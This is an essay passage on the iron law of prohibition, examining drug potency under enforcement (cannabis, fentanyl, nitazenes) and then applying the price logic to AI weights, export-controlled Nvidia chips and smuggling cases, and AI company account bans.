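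More recent data come from California, where any adult can buy cannabis legally. *Potency, Product Testing, and Market Competition in Commercialized Cannabis Markets* (Kilmer, Midgette and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 800 million transactions from the state's tracking system for legal cannabis between 2019 and 2024. The amount of THC sold rose sharply. Customers moved to stronger types of product, and the products within each type also became stronger. The median THC content on the label was over 85 percent for vape products and over 40 percent for infused pre-rolls, which are joints with added THC. Part of the rise came from testing laboratories inflating their results, but strong products still dominated the market. They were also cheap, and in most counties the median price of a 10-milligram dose was less than 30 cents.

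Keith Humphreys, the Stanford psychologist who objected to the word "iron", thinks profit explains all of this. He notes that legal wine has become stronger too, and says potency has "never had anything to do with prohibition". WNYC's *The Pitfalls of Cannabis Legalization* introduces an article in which Humphreys connects high-potency products with a sharp rise in daily use. Daily users buy far more than occasional ones, so companies profit by selling what they want. Jonathan Caulkins, one of the researchers on the California study, told Undark that strict enforcement can also raise prices and reduce purity, and that supporters of the iron law can create an illusion of evidence by choosing their examples.

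The usual reply is that California is a poor example of a legal market. According to Econlib, the state set a cultivation tax of $9.65 an ounce and an excise tax of 27 percent of the wholesale price, on top of licences and other rules. The economists Robin Goldstein and Daniel Sumner doubt that legal sellers can outcompete illegal ones under these conditions. If illegal dealers still supply many customers, the incentives of prohibition remain, and licensed shops must compete with what those dealers offer.

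The cultivation tax is also a fixed cost per unit of weight, which favours strong products. The tax on a 10-milligram dose is about 3.4 cents for cannabis with 10 percent THC and 1.1 cents for cannabis with 30 percent. This gives the stronger kind an advantage of about two cents, which is small compared with a price of nearly 30 cents, so the tax is unlikely to explain much of the trend. The USC Schaeffer Center recommends taxing potency instead of weight or price to encourage moderate use, and a state that did so would remove this advantage.

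Oklahoma might be a better test case. In an interview with their publisher, UC Press, Goldstein and Sumner describe the state's legal medical cannabis as cheap and more plentiful than illegal cannabis. If potency also rose there, it would be hard to attribute the rise to high prices or a surviving black market.

Even then, Humphreys would have shown only that products can get stronger without prohibition. Prohibition could have raised the potency of cannabis while it lasted, and better growing methods and competition for heavy users could have raised it further afterwards. Nobody knows how strong cannabis would have been in 1990 if it had been legal all along, so the American record provides little support for this account but doesn't refute it.

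The alcohol case is more informative because distilling was already an old technology in 1920, so its invention can't explain the shift from beer to spirits. Beer also came back when the ban ended. This supports a limited version of the iron law, in which a ban on a bulky, weak product moves part of the market to a compact, strong one that already exists.

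## Opioids and new synthetic drugs under enforcement

Fentanyl seems to follow the same pattern as whiskey, since it was already known and displaced a weaker, bulkier drug in an illegal market. But the ways of making and selling opioids were changing at the same time as enforcement, so the effects of these changes are harder to separate.

### From heroin to fentanyl

Beletsky and Davis blame enforcement for the moves from painkillers to heroin and from heroin to fentanyl, which is far more compact. According to a Cato Institute letter to senators, traffickers first mixed fentanyl into heroin, which made the heroin stronger, easier to smuggle and divisible into more doses. The researcher Daniel Ciccarone estimated, as reported by Undark, that all the illicit fentanyl entering the United States in 2016 would fit into about ten industrial barrels.

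Sarah Mars, who works with Ciccarone at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that a compact drug is easier to ship and hide but does not think potency alone explains fentanyl's spread. Heroin is made from poppies, which need land, good weather and freedom from disease. Anyone with the right skills and equipment can make fentanyl much more cheaply in a laboratory almost anywhere. It is also a white powder with no distinctive smell, so it is harder to recognise than the black-tar heroin sold in parts of the country.

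In The Hill's *‘Narconomics,’ not prohibition, is behind the rise in synthetic drugs* (2025), Crotty argues that traffickers want high profits and low risks and that synthetic drugs offer both. Scientific American cites a traditional estimate of $10,000 for a kilo of fentanyl in Mexico, or one cent per milligram. A counterfeit pill contains 2 to 2.5 milligrams and sells for $5 to $10, so the fentanyl in it costs two or three cents. But much of a trafficker's risk comes from the police, and soldiers can find and burn a poppy field more easily than a laboratory, so Crotty's point about risk partly supports the view that prohibition encourages synthetic drugs.

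The timing supports Mars and Crotty's account. Heroin had been illegal in the United States since the 1920s, so the ban cannot by itself explain why fentanyl took over in the 2010s. A RAND report summarised in Reason's *How Innovative Responses to Prohibition Set Off a Deadly Fentanyl Explosion* cites newer methods of synthesis, cheap international shipping and online sales, which fit the timing better. Beletsky and Davis can reply that the crackdown on painkillers was also new. The crackdown helps explain why more people wanted heroin, but not why dealers sold them fentanyl. Peter Reuter told Undark that there was little apparent demand for fentanyl at first.

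Jonathan Caulkins has a different objection, which is that traffickers don't seem to be trying to minimize bulk. Much of the fentanyl now entering the United States comes in pills that weigh about 120 milligrams and contain an average of about 2 milligrams of fentanyl, so more than 98 percent of each pill is something else. If Mexican traffickers cared about the extra bulk, Caulkins told Undark, "they'd press the pills on this side of the border."

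The filler might cost traffickers about 59 cents a pill in smuggling. This rough estimate assumes that a smuggler pays $5,000 a kilo, as in the airport bribe that Reuter and Caulkins described for heroin. A kilo holds about 8,300 pills, so the bribe adds 60 cents to each. A kilo of pure fentanyl is enough for 500,000 pills, so the same bribe would add one cent to each. Either pressing the pills in Mexico saves traffickers at least 59 cents apiece, or getting a kilo across the border costs them much less than $5,000. In both cases, saving bulk does not decide the form of the product. Compactness may still have helped fentanyl to beat heroin, but traffickers then gave up most of that advantage by shipping it as pills.

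### The 2023 supply shock

Fentanyl also provides a case in which enforcement may have made a drug weaker. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, a paper in *Science*, argue that a major disruption to the trade began around the middle of 2023. American deaths from synthetic opioids had risen more than 25-fold over 15 years to a peak of about 76,000 in 2023, and the annual rate then fell by over a third by the end of 2024. The official counts that Liu (2026) gave in testimony to a House committee are slightly lower, at 72,776 deaths in 2023 and 47,735 in 2024, but they show a similar fall. (Caulkins and Reuter are among the paper's authors, so two of the iron law's best-known critics, Caulkins and Humphreys, worked on it.)

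*Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the average purity of fentanyl powder in samples analysed by the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) peaked at about 25 percent in early 2023 and fell to about 11 percent by the end of 2024. Police and customs officers also made 37 percent fewer fentanyl seizures in the second half of 2024 than in the first half of 2023. Given the political attention to fentanyl, they had no obvious reason to search less, so there was probably less of it to find.

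Users also noticed the shortage. In *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, Vangelov and Reuter counted the threads that mentioned "drought" in a Reddit forum about fentanyl. The word appeared in 18 of 13,682 threads (about one in 760) between January 2020 and June 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 (about one in 28) between July 2023 and October 2024. Moderators banned the subject for a time because there were so many complaints.

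The argument that a change in China caused the fall in opioid deaths depends on evidence from Canada. Mexican traffickers make most of the fentanyl that Americans use, while Canadian traffickers make their own. A fight between cartels or better searches at the Mexican border should therefore not have affected Canada, but opioid deaths there started falling in the third quarter of 2023. Producers in Mexico and Canada both buy their precursors, the chemicals they turn into fentanyl, from China. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023, China removed online advertisements for precursors, closed some marketplaces and warned chemical companies about illegal sales.

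That meeting came four months after the Reddit complaints began, so it cannot have started the shortage. China may have acted earlier in the year, but little information is available about what it did. Fortune's *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* (2026) calls the paper "a bit speculative" and quotes Reuter as saying "we thought we could make a case".

If the explanation is right, this case is a counterexample to the iron law as Cowan stated it, because the drug became less potent as enforcement intensified. Fentanyl pills also became weaker. According to DEA figures in Dallas Express' *57 million lethal fentanyl doses taken off streets in historic DEA operation*, the share of pills tested by the agency that contained a potentially lethal dose fell from 76 percent in fiscal year 2023 to 29 percent in fiscal year 2025.

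Precursor controls have this effect because they raise a different cost from border searches. Let c be the cost of making one milligram of fentanyl, t the cost of smuggling one gram of product, and s the number of milligrams of fentanyl in that gram. If the filler costs nothing, each milligram delivered costs

c + t / s

Border searches raise t, which favours purer products for the same reason that it favours spirits over beer. Precursor controls raise c by the same amount at every purity, so they give no new reason to ship purer fentanyl. They do give dealers a reason to dilute what they have, and customers who cannot measure purity will often pay the same price for less of the drug. Petrova compares this to "shrinkflation" in ordinary shops. The supply shock therefore contradicts the broad law but not the price mechanism behind it.

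Seizures close to the user seem to work differently. In Marion County, Indiana, which includes Indianapolis, they did harm without anyone making the drug stronger. Undark describes a study of two years of county records in which fatal overdoses rose near the site of an opioid seizure and stayed higher for three weeks. Jennifer Carroll, who co-wrote the study, thinks people who lose a familiar dealer can no longer judge their dose.

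### Doubts about the supply shock

Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, tested whether purity and deaths moved together before the shortage as well as during it. They compared the DEA's national purity figures with fentanyl deaths in each of the four US census regions.

| Region | Change in death rate, July 2022 to September 2023 (purity up 102%) | Change in death rate, October 2023 to September 2024 (purity down 55%) |
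|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20% | −49% |
| Midwest | −45% | −48% |
| South | −15% | −47% |
| West | +9% | −44% |

In the first period, deaths rose only in the West, and fell by almost half in the Midwest while the powder was apparently doubling in strength. If purity drove deaths, they should have risen everywhere.

Two series that both fall after 2023 will appear related even if they are not. Dasgupta and colleagues demonstrated this with consumer price inflation and consumer sentiment, neither of which can cause an overdose. Before any adjustment, deaths had a correlation of 0.63 with inflation and −0.73 with sentiment, both stronger than the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues had reported for purity. After removing the trends, Dasgupta and colleagues found a significant link between purity and deaths only in the Northeast and Midwest, and only in the second period. They also doubt the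 purity figures because in 2023 and 2024 the DEA was temporarily concentrating on wholesale samples of 800 grams or more, which tend to be purer than what users buy.

Their own test is not strong either. The two periods cover only 15 and 12 months, and a single national figure is a poor measure of purity in any one region, so they could easily have missed a real effect. In a national model covering 2019 to 2024, each percentage point of purity was associated with 0.026 more monthly deaths per 100,000 people, a weak but significant link. Even if that link is entirely causal, the 13.5-point fall in purity would account for a drop of about 0.35 monthly deaths per 100,000. Deaths actually fell by 0.7 to 1.0, depending on the region, so lower purity would explain between a third and a half of the decline.

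In *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (2026), Dasgupta points out that overdose death rates had peaked in 45 states before the middle of 2023. A shortage that began in July 2023 cannot have started the decline in those states, though it could have made it much steeper. Brookings' *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* considers other possible causes from the same period: wider access to naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and to buprenorphine; more consistent pills; and the spread of xylazine, a veterinary sedative that dealers mix with fentanyl. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* puts more weight on falling drug use and on fentanyl having already saturated the market.

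In *The Overdose Decline and the Limits of Single-Cause Explanations* (2026), Jeffrey Singer, who defended the iron law before Congress, calls the paper in *Science* excellent and accepts a temporary supply shock as one possible contributor. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that dealers may be selling as many bags as before with less fentanyl in each, and that people who post on Reddit are not typical drug users. It also argues that the benefits of past disruptions did not last. American controls on methamphetamine precursors in the 2000s reduced supply for some months, but the drug then became more available and more potent.

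Most of this dispute is about why fewer people died, whereas the iron law is about potency. Evidence other than the DEA's powder samples also indicates that fentanyl became weaker in 2023 and 2024. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (2026), a study from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), found that fentanyl concentrations fell in the urine of people receiving treatment for drug problems, by 59 percent in the West between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024. The evidence linking that fall to any action by China is weaker.

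### Carfentanil and stronger powder

A defender of the iron law could argue that the weakening of fentanyl was only the first stage, and that traffickers would soon find something stronger. Carfentanil, an elephant sedative, is about 100 times as strong as fentanyl. Associated Press' *Weapons-grade chemical carfentanil surges as dangerous substitute for fentanyl* reports that DEA laboratories identified it 54 times in 2022, 145 times in 2023 and 1,400 times in 2025. DEA intelligence bulletins suggest that China's crackdown on precursors is the likely reason, because traffickers in Mexico are adding carfentanil to fentanyl that has become too weak. Both the sequence and its timing fit the iron law's prediction.

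The increase in carfentanil was small compared with the fentanyl market and mostly temporary. The drug was involved in 413 deaths in 2024, less than 1 percent of synthetic opioid deaths. *Insights into Carfentanil Use/Exposure from a Large, National Database* (2026), from the National Drug Early Warning System (NDEWS), tracked how many fentanyl-positive urine samples also contained carfentanil. The share began to climb in the second half of 2023, reached 1.80 percent in August 2025, and dropped to 0.42 percent by February 2026. Minnesota had a notable increase in 2025, when local researchers found carfentanil across the state (NDEWS, 2026), while the drug was rarely detected in St. Louis.

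In November 2025 China agreed to stop exporters from sending fentanyl ingredients to Mexican laboratories, according to the Washington Examiner's *DEA warns fentanyl in US has become ‘more unpredictable and lethal’*. Carfentanil kept declining after that. If scarce precursors were driving traffickers to carfentanil, we would expect its decline to coincide with looser controls. Traffickers may have found other precursors or decided that carfentanil was too dangerous to handle. A DEA official told the Associated Press that nobody can "just dabble" in making it.

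Fentanyl has become stronger again in the West. In the CDC study, urine concentrations there rose by 268 percent between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, to about 50 percent above their level in early 2023. In the Northeast, Midwest and South, concentrations were 34 to 65 percent lower in the third quarter of 2026 than in early 2023. Users in the West had mostly been taking counterfeit pills, but the market there moved to powder, which is usually purer. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, the share of fentanyl deaths with signs of powder rose by 74 percent, while the share with signs of pills fell by 72 percent.

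Powder also takes up less space, so this looks like the change that Caulkins said traffickers would make if bulk mattered to them. But an official told the Washington Examiner that powder makes couriers easier and cheaper to recruit, because they don't necessarily know whether they are carrying fentanyl, cocaine or methamphetamine. Enforcement probably contributes to this, since couriers presumably fear the penalties for carrying fentanyl. But the smugglers were hiding which drug it was from their own couriers, and its greater strength was a side effect.

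### Bans on named molecules

Producers can also escape a ban by changing the drug's chemistry. A drug works because its molecule fits a receptor in the brain. A chemist who adds a fluorine atom or lengthens a side chain may get a molecule that still fits but is not on the list of banned substances. The change can also defeat routine drug tests, which use antibodies that bind to a particular molecular shape and may not react to an altered one. Better-equipped laboratories can identify molecules by mass, but they have no reference sample for a drug that nobody has seen before.

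Governments can respond by banning every molecule with a certain core structure, or anything that affects the mind. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) compares these approaches using records from more than 85 percent of coroners, covering drugs that laboratories found in people who died in England, Wales and Northern Ireland between 2007 and 2022. British law first banned named drugs, then chemical families, and in May 2016 it banned the supply of any psychoactive substance not specifically exempted. China, where most of the new drugs came from, banned 116 named substances in October 2015, fentanyl-type drugs as a class in May 2019 and many families of synthetic cannabinoids in May 2021.

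When China banned one synthetic cannabinoid by name, similar drugs replaced it. Synthetic cannabinoids are laboratory-made drugs that act on the same receptors as cannabis. Laboratories detected one of them, 5F-ADB, in 50 deaths in 2018, the year China banned it, and in only five the next year. Three close relatives that had been rare or absent were detected 49 times in total that year. Total detections of synthetic cannabinoids were 87 before the switch and 89 in 2020. China's class-wide ban had a much larger effect. Detections fell from 112 in 2021 to 14 in 2022, and detections of cannabis itself did not rise to make up for it (511 and 512). Two of the drugs found in 2022 had structures that fell outside the ban, so chemists were already looking for a way round it.

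Britain had banned the supply of all these drugs five years earlier, and detections had kept rising, so a broad definition was not enough while factories abroad could still make and post the drugs. Carfentanil, the strongest drug in the records, followed the same pattern, appearing in 51 deaths in 2017, the year of China's ban, and in none after that. Rock and colleagues warn that they can show only that the dates match, and for some stimulants the decline began before China acted.

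They also found that detections of new stimulants fell from 114 in 2015 to an average of about 40 a year afterwards, while cocaine detections rose from 502 to 1,779 in 2022. They argue that the bans sent users back to cocaine, which is probably more dangerous than many of the drugs it replaced. German researchers reported a similar return to older drugs after Germany introduced a class-wide ban in 2016.

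Some people surely switched, but the figures suggest that the bans added little to the growth in cocaine deaths. Cocaine detections had already risen 90 percent in the three years before 2015, and rose 87 percent in the three years after. The new stimulants were also so rare that if every lost detection of one had become a cocaine detection, that would have added only about 75 a year to an increase of nearly 1,300. The real effect could be larger if the new drugs seldom killed people, since deaths would then understate how many people had been using them.

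Ketamine is a better example of the iron law. After Britain restricted it in 2006, sellers offered methoxetamine and related drugs as legal replacements that were stronger and lasted longer.

### Nitazenes

Supporters of the iron law now point to nitazenes, opioids that the Swiss company CIBA first made in the late 1950s and that no country approved as medicines. Pereira, Quintas and Neng (2025), in *Nitazenes*, cite the law by name and connect the drugs' spread with class-wide bans on fentanyl-type drugs in the late 2010s, after which illicit chemists searched old research papers for other opioids. Isotonitazene, the first nitazene to spread widely, appeared in Europe and North America in 2019, the year of China's fentanyl ban. Fentanyl test strips and most routine opioid tests do not detect nitazenes.

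Dozens of variants of isotonitazene followed its international scheduling in 2021, and by February 2026 governments had reported 34 of them to the United Nations. In British death records, isotonitazene detections fell from 17 in 2021 to two in 2022, after China banned the drug, while detections of other nitazenes rose from nine to 16. Scheduling one nitazene appears to encourage sellers to offer another.

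Enforcement has not reliably led sellers to offer stronger opioids. Etonitazene, at up to 1,000 times the strength of morphine, has been under international control since 1961. In 2019 sellers chose isotonitazene, which is about half as strong but was not yet controlled. Metonitazene, which accounted for 86 percent of Tennessee's nitazene deaths in 2021, is weaker still, at about 100 times the strength of morphine, or roughly equal to fentanyl. The replacements were all not yet controlled, but their strength has followed no steady trend, since some later variants are stronger than isotonitazene.

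It is harder to tell whether the fentanyl bans caused nitazenes to appear, because nitazenes are cheap enough to have spread without the bans. *Price of Nitazenes for Sale on Cryptomarkets and Surface Web Shops* (Man, Barratt and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,749 prices collected from illegal online markets between October 2021 and September 2024. The median price was $16.50 a gram for buyers who took a kilo. At that price, a nitazene twice as strong as fentanyl costs about $8 for the same effect as a gram of fentanyl, which costs $10 in Mexico. Switching to nitazenes could save a heroin dealer a great deal, but a fentanyl dealer much less. The low price therefore explains why nitazenes can replace heroin, but the bans better explain why producers would make them instead of fentanyl.

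The Taliban's ban on opium growing in Afghanistan may also have contributed to the widespread arrival of nitazenes in Britain in 2023 by making heroin scarcer in Europe, but it came too late to explain why they appeared in 2019. Britain and China banned nitazenes as a class in 2025, and it is too early for death records to show whether producers have switched to another family of opioids.

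## Which AI restrictions add a cost to each unit

The price effect that favoured whiskey over beer occurs only when every unit carries the same added cost, however strong it is. AI has no single equivalent of the litre or the kilo. The closest are copies of a model's weights, the chips that run models, and accounts with AI companies. Restrictions add very different costs to each.

### Copies of weights

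Copying a weights file uses a little electricity and takes some time. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per weight. It downloads in a little over an hour on a fast home connection of one gigabit per second. A model with 30 billion weights, compressed the same way, downloads in two minutes. The longer wait is still too short to put many people off the larger model.

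Open-weight models have no price gap for the Alchian–Allen effect to narrow, because good and poor ones are both free to download. Suppose a government banned them, and users counted the risk of downloading any model as a cost of $100. Both models would then cost $100 instead of nothing, and users would prefer the better one for the same reasons as before. They would also take the risk only once, because one copy can answer any number of requests. The risk would work like the illegal bar's membership fee, which doesn't affect what people drink. A capable model is also no easier to detect, since an encrypted copy looks like any other encrypted file of that size.

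Hardware is harder to hide. Larger models, which are usually more capable, need computers with more memory to hold their weights, so a user who feared a search would have a reason to settle for a small model on a laptop. This is the opposite of what the iron law predicts for drugs, but it is untested because no government has banned open weights for long enough to show what users would do.

The memory needs of current models partly support the argument. Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open-weight model from July 2025, has about a trillion parameters and needs about 500 gigabytes of memory even when compressed. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, but it can draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as several electric ovens. Small models are much less conspicuous. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that free programs such as Ollama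 and LM Studio run compressed models on consumer hardware, and that the Qwen3.5 models of February 2026 came with compressed versions for this purpose.

But a large model doesn't always need a server room. Two Apple desktop computers of a kind already on sale in 2025, each with 512 gigabytes of memory, can hold Kimi K2 and run it slowly for one person. A user can also rent a server from a cloud company abroad. Concealment is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for someone serving many users at once from their own machines.

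European law also gives developers a reason to keep their models small. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and places extra obligations on it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that models that run on local machines may fall below that threshold. The added compliance cost rises with the size of the training run, so it favours weaker models.

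### Chips that Nvidia designed to fit the limits

Chips are much more like bottles of liquor, because customs officers can seize them and a smuggler needs false papers and a cover story whichever chip model is in the box. The US Commerce Department began restricting chips on 7 October 2022. According to a US Department of Justice court filing, the restrictions were meant to limit China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development.

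Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, responded by designing weaker versions for China that fell just under each limit. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications and gives arithmetic speed in trillions of 16-bit operations a second.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Link to other chips (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 600 |
| A800, for China | 312 | 2.0 | 400 |
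| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800, for China | 989 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20, for China | 148 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 900 |

The 2022 rule covered only chips that were both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia therefore slowed the links between chips but not the arithmetic that AI uses. The H800 also lost most of its speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. Slower links make large models harder to train because thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results, but engineers can partly work around this.

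In October 2023 the department dropped the test on links and capped arithmetic instead, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but equally fast links and faster memory. Fast memory matters most when running a trained model, because the chip has to keep reading the weights from memory. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but good for running them.

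The government blocked the H20 too in April 2025, then allowed it again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. According to the think tank IFP (2026), a January 2026 rule allows case-by-case licences for chips up to that level and could allow exports of up to a million. That would give Chinese AI companies about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that several months passed before Chinese companies could place orders, and then only for specific institutions and uses.

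A performance limit penalises strength itself, so it has the opposite effect on strength from a cost per litre. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them versions that Nvidia had weakened to meet the limit. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought in around 140,000 chips that year, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If the figure was 140,000, legal chips outnumbered smuggled ones by about seven to one.

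The chip limits favoured features they did not measure. The H800 kept its arithmetic speed under a rule that limited links between chips, and the H20 kept its links and memory under a rule that limited arithmetic speed. Georgia's urine tests similarly favoured drugs they did not detect.

### What smugglers carried

Large-scale smuggling seems to have started once the limits covered chips' arithmetic performance. Gregory Allen, in written testimony to the House science committee, said there was no public evidence of it before October 2023, while Chinese companies could still buy the H800 legally. Industry sources told Allen that large operations were moving H100s by early 2024. By mid-2024, journalists at The Information had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

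*U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (US Department of Justice, 2025) describes a case in which Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and the company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million of the money came from China by wire transfer. In the same investigation, prosecutors allege that workers for another businessman, in American warehouses, replaced Nvidia's labels with ones naming a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts.

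The largest case involves employees of the server maker Super Micro. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, supposedly for itself. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas to fool auditors, and surveillance cameras filmed one defendant using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that, according to an updated indictment from December, some of the buyers had ties to the Chinese military.

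In October 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes a route through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, including one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. Two months before Lui's arrest, Taiwanese prosecutors had charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with B300 chips, a newer and faster generation than the H200. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that 74 of the servers reached buyers and that customs stopped the other 56, whose paperwork listed Japan as the destination.

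The cases probably cover only part of the trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power. Customs records also point to a large trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

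Some Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres instead of bringing them into China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attributes most of China's computing supply to domestic chips and rented foreign ones, and a smaller but "non-negligible" part to smuggling.

### Whether smugglers prefer the strongest chips

The Taiwan case gives a rough idea of how much smuggling adds to the price of a server. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers* reports that prosecutors put the profit on the 74 delivered servers at more than $21.2 million, or about $286,000 each. Lui allegedly paid roughly that much for a server two years earlier.

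If smugglers needed the same $286,000 margin on every eight-chip server, it would add about $36,000 to the price of each H100. The B200, the generation after the H200, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so the margin would add only about $16,000 for each H100's worth of computing. For the H20, it would add about $239,000 for the same amount of computing, so smuggling H20s would make no sense for anyone buying arithmetic speed. On these assumptions, the price effect strongly favours the best chips.

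The assumptions probably overstate the effect. Smugglers can charge more for a server that buyers want more, so their margin is unlikely to be the same for every model. Part of the cost of seizures is also proportional to the value of the goods, as it was for beer and whiskey. If smugglers lost 56 of every 130 servers, as in Taiwan, they would have to buy 76 percent more servers than they delivered, whatever the model.

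Smugglers seem to favour powerful chips. According to Swarajya's summary of a Financial Times investigation, sales began to surge in May 2025, soon after the United States blocked the H20. Distributors switched to the B200, H100 and H200, and a rack of eight B200s sold for about $545,000 to $552,000. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025) reports that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips reached China in three months, and that the B200 was the most sought-after and most widely available. So after the government banned a weak chip, buyers turned to much stronger ones, as the iron law predicts.

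A simpler explanation for the missing H20s is that Nvidia made the chip for China, so smugglers would have found few in other countries to divert. B200s were on sale around the world.

Legal buyers also wanted the B200. Wu and Olcott note that OpenAI, Google and Meta all use it, and Nvidia told investors in May 2025 that chips of the B200's generation already made up nearly 70 percent of its data-centre computing revenue. The chips in known smuggling cases changed from H100s and H200s to B200s and B300s, as they did in the legal market. Even without smuggling, demand can shift quickly towards stronger chips. According to Epoch AI, shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Broadcom makes with Google, rose about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 21 percent more powerful than in the previous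 quarter.

Some smuggled chips are fairly weak. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in USD1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* found sellers on Chinese social media offering everything from RTX 5090 gaming cards to complete B200 servers. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people in Florida with conspiring to export what MCAC's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* calls "cutting-edge" chips, but a press account says they sent 400 A100s, a model from 2020. Cost per unit can't be the only factor in which chips get smuggled, because people take these risks even for old or small ones. A buyer who already has many A100s may want more of the same.

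Showing that smuggling favours strong chips more than ordinary trade does would require comparing the chip models smuggled into China with those that companies of a similar size buy elsewhere in the same months. Estimates in H100-equivalents don't allow this comparison because they combine all chip models into one total.

The chip trade would differ from the liquor trade even if it showed a clear preference for strong chips. Many drinkers preferred beer when both beer and whiskey were legal, so Prohibition could move them to stronger drinks. Large AI companies already buy the most powerful chips they can get at legal prices. Export controls can change which chips get through, but they are unlikely to make the average chip in China more powerful than it would be under free trade.

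The H200 licences may help to test the price effect. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that smugglers might move on to Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips once the H200 was legal. The Taiwan case fits this suggestion because the B300 is a Blackwell chip, but ordinary demand for newer chips could also explain it. If legal H200s become plentiful, smuggling of H100s and H200s should stop first. The average smuggled chip would then become stronger because the weaker part of the trade had become legal, just as the average bootleg drink would have become stronger once beer was legal again.

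### Accounts with AI companies

When a company bans an account, the user loses access and any fee already paid, but no physical product. To open another account, the user needs a new email address, payment card and phone number, and perhaps another person's identity documents. Users in a country that the company refuses to serve face similar costs before they can start. These are all costs per account, and their effect on behaviour depends on what triggers a ban.

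Suppose an account costs $20 a month and replacing a banned one costs $50. If a fifth of accounts are banned each month regardless of use, the expected monthly cost of an account rises to $30. That is 30 cents per request for someone who makes 100 requests a month, and 3 cents for someone who makes 1,000. Heavy use would be cheaper per request even without bans, but the risk of a ban raises the saving from 18 cents to 27. People would have more reason to share an account and use it as much as the company allows.

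The same fixed cost would also favour expensive subscriptions. Adding an expected $10 to a $20 plan and a $200 plan cuts the price ratio from 10 to 7, so some users would switch to the $200 plan, which has the more capable model. This is the closest match in AI to the apples example, although the comparison holds only if both plans carry the same risk.

Companies often look for unusually heavy use, however, which reverses the prediction. Suppose the company bans every account that sends more than 500 requests a month. Sending 1,000 requests from one account would cost $70, including the replacement, while sending 500 from each of two accounts would cost $40, so users would open more accounts and use each one lightly. If the company instead judged each request separately, with the same chance of a ban each time, the expected loss per request would be the same however many requests an account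 sent, and users would have no new reason to concentrate their requests or spread them out.

Strict checks at sign-up should therefore produce fewer, busier accounts, while monitoring for heavy use should produce more accounts with less activity on each. Rivals who use many accounts to copy a model by distillation fit the prediction for monitoring, but they might need many accounts anyway to get around ordinary usage limits. A proper test would compare requests per account before and after a company changed its rules, but only the company has that data.

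| Unit | Cost that restrictions add | What the theory predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of weights | Almost nothing per copy, but large models need hardware that is harder to hide | No price effect; fear of detection favours smaller, weaker models | Kimi K2's memory needs fit the argument, though two desktop computers can run it; no lasting ban to observe |
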